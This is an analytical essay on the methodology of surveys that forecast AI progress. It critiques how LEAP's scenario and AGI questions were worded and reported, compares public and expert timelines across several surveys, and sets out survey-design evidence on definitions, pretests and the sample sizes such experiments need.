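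Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, thought the answers showed little sign of a problem. Experts expected only 28% of the panel to choose slow progress, so they did not seem to find that scenario wildly ambitious. Bouchard had a good reply, which was that people could have taken a figure of 95% just as easily as evidence that respondents had seen through the wording. A split ballot could settle the question by giving a random half of respondents an extra scenario in which AI stalls.

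Murphy wrote that LEAP includes tests of framing and of the way it collects answers, and that the institute would share more about them later. It is unclear whether the institute has published any results, and its 2026 post on the eighth survey doesn't mention any.

### A share of the panel is not a probability

Bouchard's second objection was that Murphy and colleagues had reported predicted vote shares as probabilities. Their first version gave experts' average answer as a "23% chance" that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, but respondents had predicted the share of votes that scenario would get. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the national vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

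Three invented forecasters show how little the share reveals about the probability.

| What the forecaster believes | Answer for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| The vote will certainly be 30% rapid, 50% moderate and 20% slow | 30% | 0% |
| There is a 30% chance that everyone chooses rapid, and otherwise nobody will | 30% | 30% |
| The vote will certainly be 34% rapid, 33% moderate and 33% slow | 34% | 100% |

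The first forecaster is sure that rapid progress will not win and the third is sure that it will, but their answers differ by only four points.

The second forecaster's answer depends on how the institute scores forecasts, since the share will be either 0% or 100%. Bouchard raised this problem with a question about a volcano: if you think there is a 51% chance that it will erupt by 2050, what percentage of volcanologists should you expect to say that it has? Bouchard thought the answer had to be 100%, the more likely result. That would be the best answer if the penalty were the size of the miss. But Murphy and colleagues normally score single-number forecasts by squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, so the best answer is 51%, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

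Few respondents could have worked this out, because the question told them only that the institute would use an "intersubjective metric" to encourage truthful answers. Such metrics score forecasts by comparing them with other people's, and the institute was still running experiments to choose one.

The average share does have an interpretation as a probability. It is the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose rapid progress. To get from this to the chance that progress really will be rapid, we need to know how well respondents expect the panel to recognise it. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel expected to choose it if it happens, and b the share expected to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share s is then

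s = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

which gives p = (s − b) ÷ (a − b).

The table applies this formula to the experts' average of 23%, supposing that they all made the same assumptions about the panel.

| Choose "rapid" if it happens (a) | Choose "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Implied chance of rapid progress (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |

The original wording was nearly right if respondents trust the panel's judgement, but if they expect the panel to be badly divided whatever happens, the same 23% implies a much lower chance of rapid progress. The public's slightly higher average of 26% could therefore reflect lower confidence that experts will agree, rather than higher expectations of AI. On the Technological Richter Scale, where respondents gave their own probabilities, the public expected less from AI than the experts did.

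Murphy at first defended reporting the shares as probabilities, as long as the report made clear that they were for the best-matching scenario. Another forum user, titotal, took up the objection, and by early December the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Asking about a future vote lets the institute reward accurate forecasts, which it can't do for an opinion that nobody will check.

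The correction fixes the description of the results, but not the answers of people who misunderstood the question. One LEAP forecaster said on the forum that he had thought it asked for the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. Murphy and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote in a footnote that participants gave "the probability" that panellists would choose each scenario. Since both an experienced forecaster and the people who wrote the question misread it, many members of the public probably did too.

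Predicting a share makes more sense when the level of agreement is itself of interest. LEAP's second survey asked what percentage of its experts would agree by the end of 2030 that problems such as made-up answers and a lack of long-term memory were serious limitations of the best AI systems. There is no clear point at which a limitation becomes serious, so the share of experts who still consider it serious is a useful measure.

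### LEAP's question about AGI

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI by name. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who was better than 90% of their peers in 2025. Second, running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

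Respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then forecast the year, assuming this happens. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

This question avoids one problem with the scenarios because respondents gave the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, which will either happen or not. But the dates are easy to misread. A heading in the institute's post gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without stating the assumption that it will occur before 2100.

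The overall probability for any year is the conditional probability multiplied by 80%. This is the same calculation as for a milestone that may never arrive, except that the remaining 20% covers both "never" and "after 2100". The table shows this calculation for someone whose answers all match the expert medians.

| By | Probability if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
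| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This forecaster gives AGI only a 40% chance of being recognized by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives a date of about 2057.

The adjustment is much larger for people who are less sure that the panel will ever agree. With the same conditional dates, the date for even odds is about 2052 if the probability of agreement is 95%, and about 2077 if it is 60%. If the probability is below 50%, there is no such date before 2100.

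The 2057 date combines two separate medians, so it describes a hypothetical expert rather than the median of the experts' overall forecasts. This can misrepresent the group, because people who are confident that AGI will arrive may also expect it sooner. The institute could get the right figure by calculating each expert's overall date and taking the median of those dates.

The post also gives two definitions of AGI. A footnote dates its arrival to the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is stricter than the main text in comparing the AI with the best person in a field rather than someone at the 90th percentile, but looser in having no cost limit and allowing the system to do badly in a few occupations. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. Respondents presumably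 saw the main text's definition, so a reader who relies on the footnote will attach the 2050 date to a different milestone.

The 2050 date and the 2047 date for HLMI from AI Impacts also refer to different events, so the first shouldn't be treated as an update of the second. HLMI includes physical tasks, requires AI to be cheaper than human workers, and doesn't depend on whether a panel agrees that it has arrived.

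### What the AGI question asks of a lay respondent

To answer the AGI question properly, a member of the public has to forecast what AI will be able to do, predict how a group of experts will judge it, and then give a year assuming most of the group agrees. The second step is especially difficult for someone who has never met an AI researcher. It also covers such a long period that the experts may not have been born yet.

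A hypothetical respondent, Ana, gives AGI a 60% chance of existing before 2100. She thinks there is a 90% chance that most of the panel will recognise it if it exists, and a 5% chance that most will wrongly announce it if it doesn't. Her answer to the first part should be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5%, or 56%. If AGI arrives, her best guess is 2045, but she expects the panel to argue about it for five years, so her answer to the second part should be 2050.

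Ana could easily give other answers without changing her beliefs about AI. If she overlooks the panel, she will say 60% and 2045. If she remembers the panel but overlooks the instruction to assume that it agrees, she will look for the year in which her overall probability reaches 50%. This requires a conditional probability of 89%, which she may not reach until decades after 2050.

Distrust of experts could have a similar effect. A respondent might be sure that AGI will arrive by 2040 but think academics will never admit it. That respondent should give a low probability, just like someone who thinks AGI is impossible.

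The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public, but its post doesn't report the public's answers to the AGI question. The public's date of 2037 for eight-hour software tasks came from a question that didn't require people to predict what experts would say. If the institute published the public's date for AGI, a late year could mean that people expect slow progress, doubt that experts will agree, or missed the word "if".

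## Why the public and experts appear to disagree about timelines

In older surveys, the public expected human-level machines to arrive decades earlier than AI researchers did, but the public in LEAP expects slower progress than its experts do on most questions. The table sets out the main comparisons. Each year shown is when the group's forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Public sample | Milestone or quantity | Public | Experts | Same question? |
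|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, published 2018 | Readers of a news article about AI | HLMI | 2039 | 2061 | Probably |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | 2,000 US adults | HLMI | 2026 | 2061 | No |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | 825 US adults | AI with subjective experience | 2050 | 2050 | Yes |
| LEAP, 2025 | About 1,400 US adults, mostly keen survey-takers | Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | 50% | 75% | Yes |
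| LEAP, 2025 | Same panel | Share of US work hours that AI assists in 2030 | 10% | 18% | Yes |
| LEAP, 2026 | Same panel | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | Yes |

The Center for the Governance of AI reports the Walsh figures from Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018) and presents both dates as forecasts of the same milestone, so the 22-year gap between them probably didn't come from different definitions. But Walsh's non-experts had chosen to read an article about AI, and people with that interest may expect faster progress than most. The two expert dates of 2061 match by coincidence, since Walsh questioned his own experts and Zhang and Dafoe took their date from the 2016 survey of researchers.

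The gap between the public and experts in LEAP is fairly consistent, but the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts, from 14 questions where it is clear which answers mean more AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%, with no statistically significant difference on the rest. If we pick one expert and one member of the public at random and ignore ties, the expert will give the higher figure for work hours about 65% of the time. Across all 68 forecasts, the expert will expect more progress about 58% of the time.

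### Whether the gap really reversed

The table's two gaps between public and expert timelines concern different milestones, so they don't by themselves show that the public's position relative to experts changed. The public's forecast was 35 years earlier than the experts' for HLMI, which covers nearly every kind of work, and seven years later for the benchmark in LEAP's 2026 question, which covers only software. The questions about FrontierMath and work hours aren't about when a milestone will arrive.

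People's forecasts for narrow and broad milestones can also imply different rates of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, including for FrontierMath. But it notes that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still put HLMI decades away, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure progress towards it. Its example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades.

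LEAP's public respondents could therefore expect lower FrontierMath scores than the experts do and still expect HLMI sooner. The Sentience Institute found that Americans expected AGI and human-level AI soon, which suggests that they still gave early dates for broad milestones after 2018.

Even within LEAP, the public sometimes expects more AI progress than the experts do. The public gave the rapid scenario an average of 26%, and the experts gave it 23%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the public also expects at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees to each report a $10 billion valuation sooner than the experts do (a median of 2031, against 2032). LEAP also asked what share of sales of newly approved drugs would come from drugs that AI helped to discover. The public's median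 was higher than the experts' for 2027 (2.5% against 1.6%) but lower for 2040 (15% against 25%).

The institute recruited and paid this panel in much the same way throughout, but the public's forecasts were not below the experts' on every question. Recruitment and pay may have had some effect, but the subject of the question must matter too.

Which subjects lead the public to expect faster progress than experts do is less clear. Broad descriptions of what AI can do may have this effect, as the results for HLMI and the rapid scenario suggest. But the public expected less than experts on the Technological Richter Scale, which is just as broad. In 2025 the public gave an average chance of 43% that AI's impact by 2040 will at least equal that of electricity or cars, while experts gave 63%. Perhaps the public expects AI to become very capable without changing society as much as experts think it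 will.

### What else differed between the surveys

The public and the experts in LEAP saw the same questions and background text, unlike the public and the researchers in Zhang and Dafoe's comparison. That could help explain why the gap between public and expert forecasts is in opposite directions in the two comparisons.

The low current figures that LEAP displays are a plausible cause of the apparent disagreement, since they could lower the public's forecasts more than the experts'. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were given no such figure. LEAP's data cannot confirm or rule out this explanation, because all its participants saw the same figures.

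The samples differed too. Murphy and colleagues first invited about 2,600 people from CloudResearch Connect, a platform for paid online studies. These people had already taken part in demanding projects for the institute that lasted several weeks. The researchers then sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school, because too few from these groups had responded. They weighted the answers by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party.

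Weighting hardly changed the public's results, moving no forecast by much more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers were spread. But weighting can correct only for the traits it includes, and willingness to spend weeks on forecasting wasn't one of them. People who enjoy forecasting may have learned that dramatic predictions usually fail, and so expect less from AI than other people of the same age, income and party. If so, LEAP's public participants would give later dates than Zhang and Dafoe's respondents even if Americans in general had not changed their minds.

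LEAP also used a wider range of experts than the 2016 survey, which questioned machine learning researchers. LEAP includes economists, policy specialists and people from industry. The type of expert probably matters less within LEAP. Murphy and colleagues compared its expert categories and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance.

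Respondents also had different incentives. Zhang and Dafoe's sample earned nothing extra for being right, whereas LEAP offers prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. LEAP also pays experts about $167 per survey and members of the public $8, or roughly $227 and $17 an hour at the median times of 44 and 29 minutes. Prizes could make people stay close to past trends, or they could encourage extreme answers from people who want to beat everyone else. LEAP offered prizes to all its groups, so their effect is unknown.

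### Whether careless answers explain the gap

Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers had pulled the public's forecasts down. They used earlier forecasts by 832 of their public participants on 24 questions about events less than six months away, such as how warm May 2025 would be in the United States compared with previous years, and what Meta's share price would be at the end of that month. They split these people into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, then compared the two groups' forecasts about AI.

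The more accurate and less accurate halves of the respondents gave statistically indistinguishable answers on half of the 68 forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress than the other half on 28% of the forecasts and more on 22%. If careless answers had caused the gap with experts, the more accurate half should generally have been closer to the experts, but it was not.

On some questions, people with a better forecasting record were further from the experts. They tended to give lower forecasts for the share of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, where the public's median for 2030 (12%) was already below the experts' (20%). They also tended to give higher forecasts for investment in AI and for the use of AI companions. All these relationships were weak, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.27.

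This is good evidence against carelessness as the main cause. It is weaker evidence about the role of AI knowledge, because someone can forecast temperatures and share prices well without knowing what a benchmark is. The comparison also can't show whether the wording affected the public as a whole, since both halves read the same questions. If a displayed figure lowered every lay forecast by ten points, the two halves would still agree.

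### How much beliefs have changed since 2018

Researchers have changed their forecasts. AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. The forecast for automating every occupation was 2098, still 56 years later than the HLMI forecast.

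The survey went to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of them remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

The researchers' date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, which is just over half of the 35-year gap in Zhang and Dafoe's comparison. If the public's date were still 2026, it would still be 16 years earlier than the researchers'. The gap would have reversed only if the public's date had moved past 2042. That is possible, because no published survey seems to have asked the public Zhang and Dafoe's question again, but nothing in the other surveys suggests so large a move.

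The Forecasting Research Institute measured changes over a much shorter period by asking its LEAP panel about the Technological Richter Scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 means the technology of the century. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25. These changes are small, but they come from the same people answering the same question, and they fit the idea that experts have raised their expectations more than the public has.

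The older comparisons and LEAP therefore differ partly because experts changed their views. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from asking about narrow milestones instead of broad ones, since the public still gives early dates for some broad milestones. The effects of sampling, prizes and displayed figures are unknown because all three changed together.

### The same scenarios with different experts

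A gap between the public and experts can also change because of the experts. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 much like those in LEAP's first survey, but they gave the probability of each scenario instead of predicting how a panel would vote.

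LEAP ran a shortened version of the survey in February 2026, and Karger and colleagues compare the two sets of answers in an appendix. The table gives the median probability of the rapid scenario. "AI experts" here means company staff and policy researchers, while LEAP's total for all experts also includes computer scientists.

| Group | Economic-effects survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
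| AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| All experts | 10% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 19% | 20% |

In the economic-effects survey, the public thought rapid progress was almost twice as likely as the experts did, but in LEAP the two groups agreed. The public gave nearly the same answer in both surveys, while the experts' answer was twice as high in LEAP. Someone who saw only one survey would misjudge how stable the gap is.

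Karger and colleagues suggest that differences in the samples and in timing could explain this. Economists made up 57% of their experts but 23% of LEAP's. That can't be the whole explanation, because LEAP's economists also gave twice the probability that theirs did. The two teams may have recruited different sorts of economist, or news about AI over the winter may have impressed experts more than the public. Shortening the survey could also have had an effect, since people who answer many questions about the economy may think harder about what would slow AI down.

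The comparison also offers a partial check on LEAP's public sample. Karger and colleagues recruited their public sample from the same online platform, but they do not describe choosing people for their past engagement. The two samples gave similar probabilities for all three scenarios, so choosing engaged participants may not have mattered much for this question. Neither sample represents people who never take paid surveys online.

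Experts and the public also agreed closely on economic growth. In the economic-effects survey, the median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% among experts and 2.4% among the public. Both groups expected 3.5% if the rapid scenario came true. These figures include 113 of the 121 experts but only 295 of the 401 members of the public, probably because more of the public's answers failed the team's coherence checks. The public's figure may therefore mostly reflect the views of its more careful members.

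### Close on hours, far apart on years

In its 2026 survey, LEAP asked the public and experts two questions about the same benchmark, and the groups disagreed much more on the second. The first question was what length of software task AI would manage 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The public's median answer was 3 hours and the experts' was 3.4. The second was when that length would reach eight hours, and the groups' answers were seven years apart.

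Anchoring would produce this contrast. The institute's post doesn't say outright that respondents saw the baseline of 1.5 hours, but LEAP normally displays such figures. Someone with no idea how fast AI is improving can double the baseline and answer 3 hours, which is close to the experts' answer. The baseline is less helpful for choosing a year for the eight-hour milestone, so people may fall back on a general feeling about how quickly technology moves, which probably differs more between the groups.

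Extending the short-term forecasts sharpens the contrast. The table extends them from 20 April, when the survey opened, assuming that the task length either keeps growing by the same number of hours each month or keeps doubling at the same pace.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours, if growth stays steady | Eight hours, if doubling continues | Group's own date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
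| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2029 | 2027 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' two answers fit steady growth. The experts' answers imply some slowdown, and the public's imply a large one. The public's median forecast was a gain of 1.5 hours in just over eight months, but the date it gave implies that gaining the next five hours would take about ten years.

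Several explanations other than anchoring fit these numbers. Two groups that start from the same figure but expect different growth rates will be close together after a few months and far apart after a few years, even if the figure doesn't bias either group. The gaps are also in different units. At the short-term rate the public expects, progress would take about two months to cover the 0.4 hours between the groups. That difference sounds small mainly because the deadline was so near.

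The public may also have reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a belief that a full day's work requires planning that today's AI can't do. If respondents saw the baseline, they probably had it in mind when they chose a date, so comparing the two questions doesn't separate answers given with an anchor from answers given without one. To show anchoring, researchers would need to ask another randomly chosen group to forecast the end of 2026 without seeing the 1.5-hour baseline. An experiment that varied the baseline and the type of question separately could show how much each affects forecasts.

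### Why later accuracy can't settle which wording was better

As LEAP's deadlines pass, the institute will be able to say which group forecast better. It might seem that accuracy could also show which wording best captured what people believed. But a forecast's error has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (belief − outcome) + (forecast − belief).

The first bracket is how wrong the person's belief was, and the second is how far the wording moved the answer from that belief. Checking the answer's accuracy gives only their total, and the two parts can cancel out.

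Suppose a respondent believes that AI will solve 40% of a set of problems by some date, and it actually solves 70%. If the question is worded neutrally, she says 40% and is off by 30 points. If it opens with a glowing account of recent progress, she says 65% and is off by only 5. The second answer is a much better forecast but a worse record of what she believed before reading the account. If the account changed her mind, 65% is what she believes now.

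Even the accuracy of a forecast can be hard to establish, as the FrontierMath benchmark shows. LEAP's respondents saw a best score of 19%, which rose to 29% in August 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems from the benchmark's fourth tier. Those problems are harder than the three tiers in LEAP's question, so both groups' forecasts for 2030 now look too low, though the experts' 75% looks closer than the public's 50%.

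The official result could still be closer to the public's forecast. Under LEAP's rules, if the problems change, the institute will have the models tested on the original set from April 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original set had errors, and every error caused the benchmark to reject a correct answer, a perfect model would score 58%, which is nearer to the public's forecast than to the experts'. Many of the errors were probably less serious, but which forecast proves closer could depend on how the institute treats faulty problems.

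Adding more questions helps less than one might expect, because many of the outcomes depend on how fast AI improves overall. A wording that raises forecasts will look accurate on maths, software and driverless cars if progress is faster than people expect, and inaccurate on all three if progress stalls. Murphy and colleagues note that in an earlier project, experts and superforecasters both significantly underestimated in 2022 how far AI would advance by 2025. A wording that inflated everyone's answers would have looked accurate in that project, whatever the respondents believed.

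Dates for broad milestones are even harder to check. In 2018, the public gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, so if it hasn't arrived by the end of this year, that will count only slightly against the forecast. People will also disagree about whether AI can do "almost all" economically relevant tasks. The researchers' date of 2042 is still 16 years away.

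## How to design and test the questions

An explanation can improve a forecast only if respondents read it and apply it to the event they are forecasting. Survey researchers have tested whether people read and apply definitions of everyday words such as "furniture" and "job". Because these words have official definitions, researchers can count wrong answers.

### Whether respondents use explanations

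Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad had professional interviewers telephone people in a laboratory, who answered from invented documents such as shopping receipts. One question was whether a character had bought household furniture. People almost always answered correctly in simple cases, such as a receipt for an end table, but much less often in awkward ones, such as a receipt for a floor lamp, which the official definition excludes.

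*Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober) compares accuracy in awkward cases under five sets of rules for interviewers. Accuracy was 28% when interviewers could explain nothing and 87% when they could explain in their own words whenever they thought it would help. Under the other three sets of rules, which limited explanations more (for example, to reading out a definition on request), it was between 55% and 66%. In *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker), the median interview took 3.4 minutes with no explanations and 11.5 minutes when interviewers could explain most freely. Each extra minute added about seven percentage points to accuracy.

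Real answers also include cases that are hard to classify. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000), interviewers asked 227 Americans ten questions about their homes and purchases, then asked them again about a week later. In the second interview, interviewers could explain what the questions meant to a randomly chosen half of the respondents. This half changed 21.8% of their answers, compared with 11.0% in the other half. One respondent had counted five people living at home, including a sister at college, but changed the answer to four after hearing that students living away don't count. Of the purchases people listed, 95% fitted the official definitions when interviewers could explain them, compared with 57% when they could not.

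In the transcribed interviews, respondents asked for an explanation on only 4% of questions, and interviewers volunteered almost all the other explanations. People who have misunderstood a common word usually don't realize it, and AI milestones contain many such words. Someone who reads that a machine can do a task "without help" is unlikely to ask whether a technician may restart it.

Some survey organisations worry that interviewers who explain questions freely will steer people towards different answers. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, tested this in a national face-to-face survey and found that free explanation improved answers without substantially increasing differences between interviewers. But many AI surveys run online, where no interviewer can notice that a respondent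 is confused and explain the question.

### Where to put a definition on the screen

Online surveys often put definitions behind a link, and most people never open them. Conrad, Couper and colleagues (2006), in *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys*, asked people how much they ate of four foods or nutrients, each with a definition they could click on. Only 13.8% opened any, and 89% of the definitions opened were for technical terms such as "polyunsaturated fatty acid". Few people looked up "vegetables", although its definition included French fries, which some of them would not have expected. Respondents to an AI survey would probably look up "benchmark" and skip "task", even though different readings of "task" could change their forecasts more.

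Far fewer people saw definitions when they had to click for them. In a second experiment, with 3,050 people and mostly everyday terms, 36.5% saw at least one definition when it appeared as soon as the mouse pointer touched the word, compared with 8.9% when it took one click and 6.5% when it took two.

Telling people why they need definitions can make them more likely to look them up. In a laboratory study that Conrad and Schober describe, people clicked for a definition in 83% of awkward cases when told this would ensure they understood correctly, but in only 23% when told just that definitions were available. In *Increasing Respondents' Use of Definitions in Web Surveys*, however, Peytchev and colleagues (2010) gave some people practice questions designed to get them to use definitions, and these people requested fewer. Respondents consulted definitions more when the text was always on the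 screen than when they had to move the mouse to see it.

Respondents may not read a definition even when it is visible. Spiegelman and Conrad (2025), in *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, timed how long online workers spent on each page. Workers stayed long enough to read the definition 29% of the time when it was a dense paragraph and 65% of the time when it was a short bulleted version, partly because there was less to read. For the bulleted version, the share fell from 88% on the first question to 40% on the second, so a survey with one essential definition should put it early.

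Studies conflict on whether a definition should come before or after the question. Redline (2011), in *Clarifying Survey Questions*, found that people were least likely to follow instructions placed after the question and more likely to follow those before it. *The use and positioning of clarification features in web surveys* (2015) reports three online surveys in which explanations worked best just after the question and worst before it. Designers should therefore test the position for their own question.

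Redline's best results came from a third arrangement, which turns the definition into a series of questions. A survey about AI and jobs could ask first about software, then about robots, and finally about all work. Respondents can't skip the distinction because they have to answer a question about it. But the earlier questions can also change the forecast. AI researchers who had just considered surgeons and which job would be automated last gave very late dates for automating every occupation.

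### When careful wording fails

Murphy and colleagues dropped LEAP's question about AI in schools because forecasters read it in opposite ways, even though it was carefully written. Adding more text might not have helped, since people who think they understand a question have little reason to study its rules.

LEAP also collects written reasons, which averaged 92 words per forecast among experts. These reasons can reveal a misreading that the number alone would not show. A respondent who writes that "most schools will have an AI tutor by then" is forecasting how many schools use AI, but the question was about lesson time. However, researchers read these reasons only after they have paid for the survey and collected the answers.

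*Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* (Presser, Couper and colleagues, 2004) points out that only a pretest can show in advance whether a questionnaire will cause problems. Three kinds of pretest are suitable for questions about AI timelines.

In a cognitive interview, a respondent thinks aloud while answering, and an interviewer asks what particular words meant to them. This can reveal misreadings the designers did not anticipate. A few interviews are enough to find common problems but not to measure how common they are. If 20% of people misread a question in the same way, 15 interviews have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% do, the chance is 54%. Designers should interview some experts too, because specialists may bring a technical meaning to an ordinary word. Interviewers also have to avoid leading questions. "Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can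 Promote Acquiescence" (Conrad and colleagues, *methods, data, analyses*, 2025) identifies one danger, that probing can make respondents more likely to agree.

Comprehension checks measure how common a known misreading is. For example, respondents could read about a machine that can do every office job but that no company has bought, then say whether the milestone has been reached. If the milestone doesn't require adoption, the right answer is yes. The check should come after the forecast, because otherwise it acts as another explanation of the question.

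Dropping everyone who fails the check can create a false wording effect. Suppose half of a sample is keen and forecasts 2035, while the other half is casual and forecasts 2055. Only the keen half passes the check with a short question, but everyone passes with an explained one. Among those who pass, the average forecast is then 2035 for the short version and 2045 for the explained one, even though the explanation changed nobody's forecast. Researchers should compare everyone they assigned to each version and report the pass rates separately.

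Anchoring vignettes show what people count as reaching a milestone. (The name doesn't refer to anchoring on a number.) Everyone reads the same descriptions of imaginary systems and says which of them have reached the milestone. One system might write reports that a manager has to correct, a second might write reports that need no correction, and a third might also run the meetings. If most of the public says the first system has reached the milestone and most experts say only the third has, the two groups have been forecasting different events.

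Researchers can then compare the forecasts of members of the public and experts who drew the line in the same place. This assumes that everyone pictures the imaginary systems in the same way and judges them by the standard they used in their forecast. These people may also differ in other ways, so the comparison can suggest that wording caused a gap in forecasts but can't prove it.

### The same words or the same meaning

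When the public and experts get identical text, as in LEAP, anyone can check that the wording matches. Readers then can't attribute a gap between the two groups' forecasts to one group getting an easier milestone, whereas they can with Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

The argument for giving each group a different text is that people can take the same words to describe different events. A machine learning researcher may take "AI system" to include several models working together with software tools, while someone else pictures a single chatbot. The groups then answer different questions despite the identical wording, as happened with the respondent who counted a sister at college. A plainer text for the public could bring the two meanings closer together.

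Rewriting a definition in simpler words can easily change the milestone. Suppose experts read that machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and the public reads that machines can do "everything people do at work". The second text is easier to understand but drops the conditions about quality and cost. Designers can catch such changes by trying to invent a case that meets one definition and not the other. For example, a machine that does every job adequately, but at ten times the price of a human worker, meets only the second definition.

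It is usually safest to show everyone the same rules, in words the public can follow. Experts may find this slow, but they can still answer the questions. If some terms need a different explanation for each audience, the designers should test both texts on both groups. Texts with the same meaning should produce similar forecasts within each group. To check this, the designers have to state beforehand how big a difference they would tolerate, then confirm that the confidence interval rules out anything bigger. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small sample can miss a large effect.

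### Testing the wording on both groups

A split ballot among the public shows how an explanation changes lay forecasts, but not whether it changes the gap between lay and expert forecasts. To measure that gap with and without the explanation, researchers need a crossed design, in which they randomly give half of the public respondents and half of the experts a short version of the question, and give everyone else the same question with an explanation.

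Let G be the lay-expert gap, meaning the public's median year minus the experts'. The explanation's effect on the gap is then

G(explained) − G(short).

The table gives three invented results for a survey in 2026.

| Version | Public | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2046 | 2036 | 10 years |
| Explained, first result | 2051 | 2041 | 10 years |
| Explained, second result | 2041 | 2036 | 5 years |
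| Explained, third result | 2036 | 2031 | 5 years |

In the first result, the explanation moves both groups' forecasts five years later, so the gap between them stays the same. If researchers had given the explanation only to the public, they would have compared 2051 with 2036 and reported a gap of 15 years.

In the second result, the explanation halves the gap by changing only the public's forecasts. If the explanation only clarified the definition, about half of the original gap came from the public picturing a different event from the experts. If it also included recent benchmark scores, the public may have learned something the experts already knew, in which case the original gap was a real difference in belief. A first experiment should therefore add either a definition or background facts, not both.

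The gap also halves in the third result, but here both groups cut their expected wait by half, so the public's wait is still twice as long as the experts', at 10 years against 5. The explanation brought the groups closer if researchers compare differences in years, but not if they compare ratios of waiting times. They should choose one measure before they see the answers.

### How many people the experiment needs

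Small wording effects are hard to detect, even in one group. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new wording raises the share of people who expect a milestone by 2040 from 50% to 60%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of people needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance when testing for a difference in either direction. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Putting in the two shares gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per version.

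A change in the gap is harder to detect because it combines four estimates, each with its own sampling error. If each version goes to n_E experts and n_L members of the public, the smallest change the experiment can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (2 ÷ n_E + 2 ÷ n_L)].

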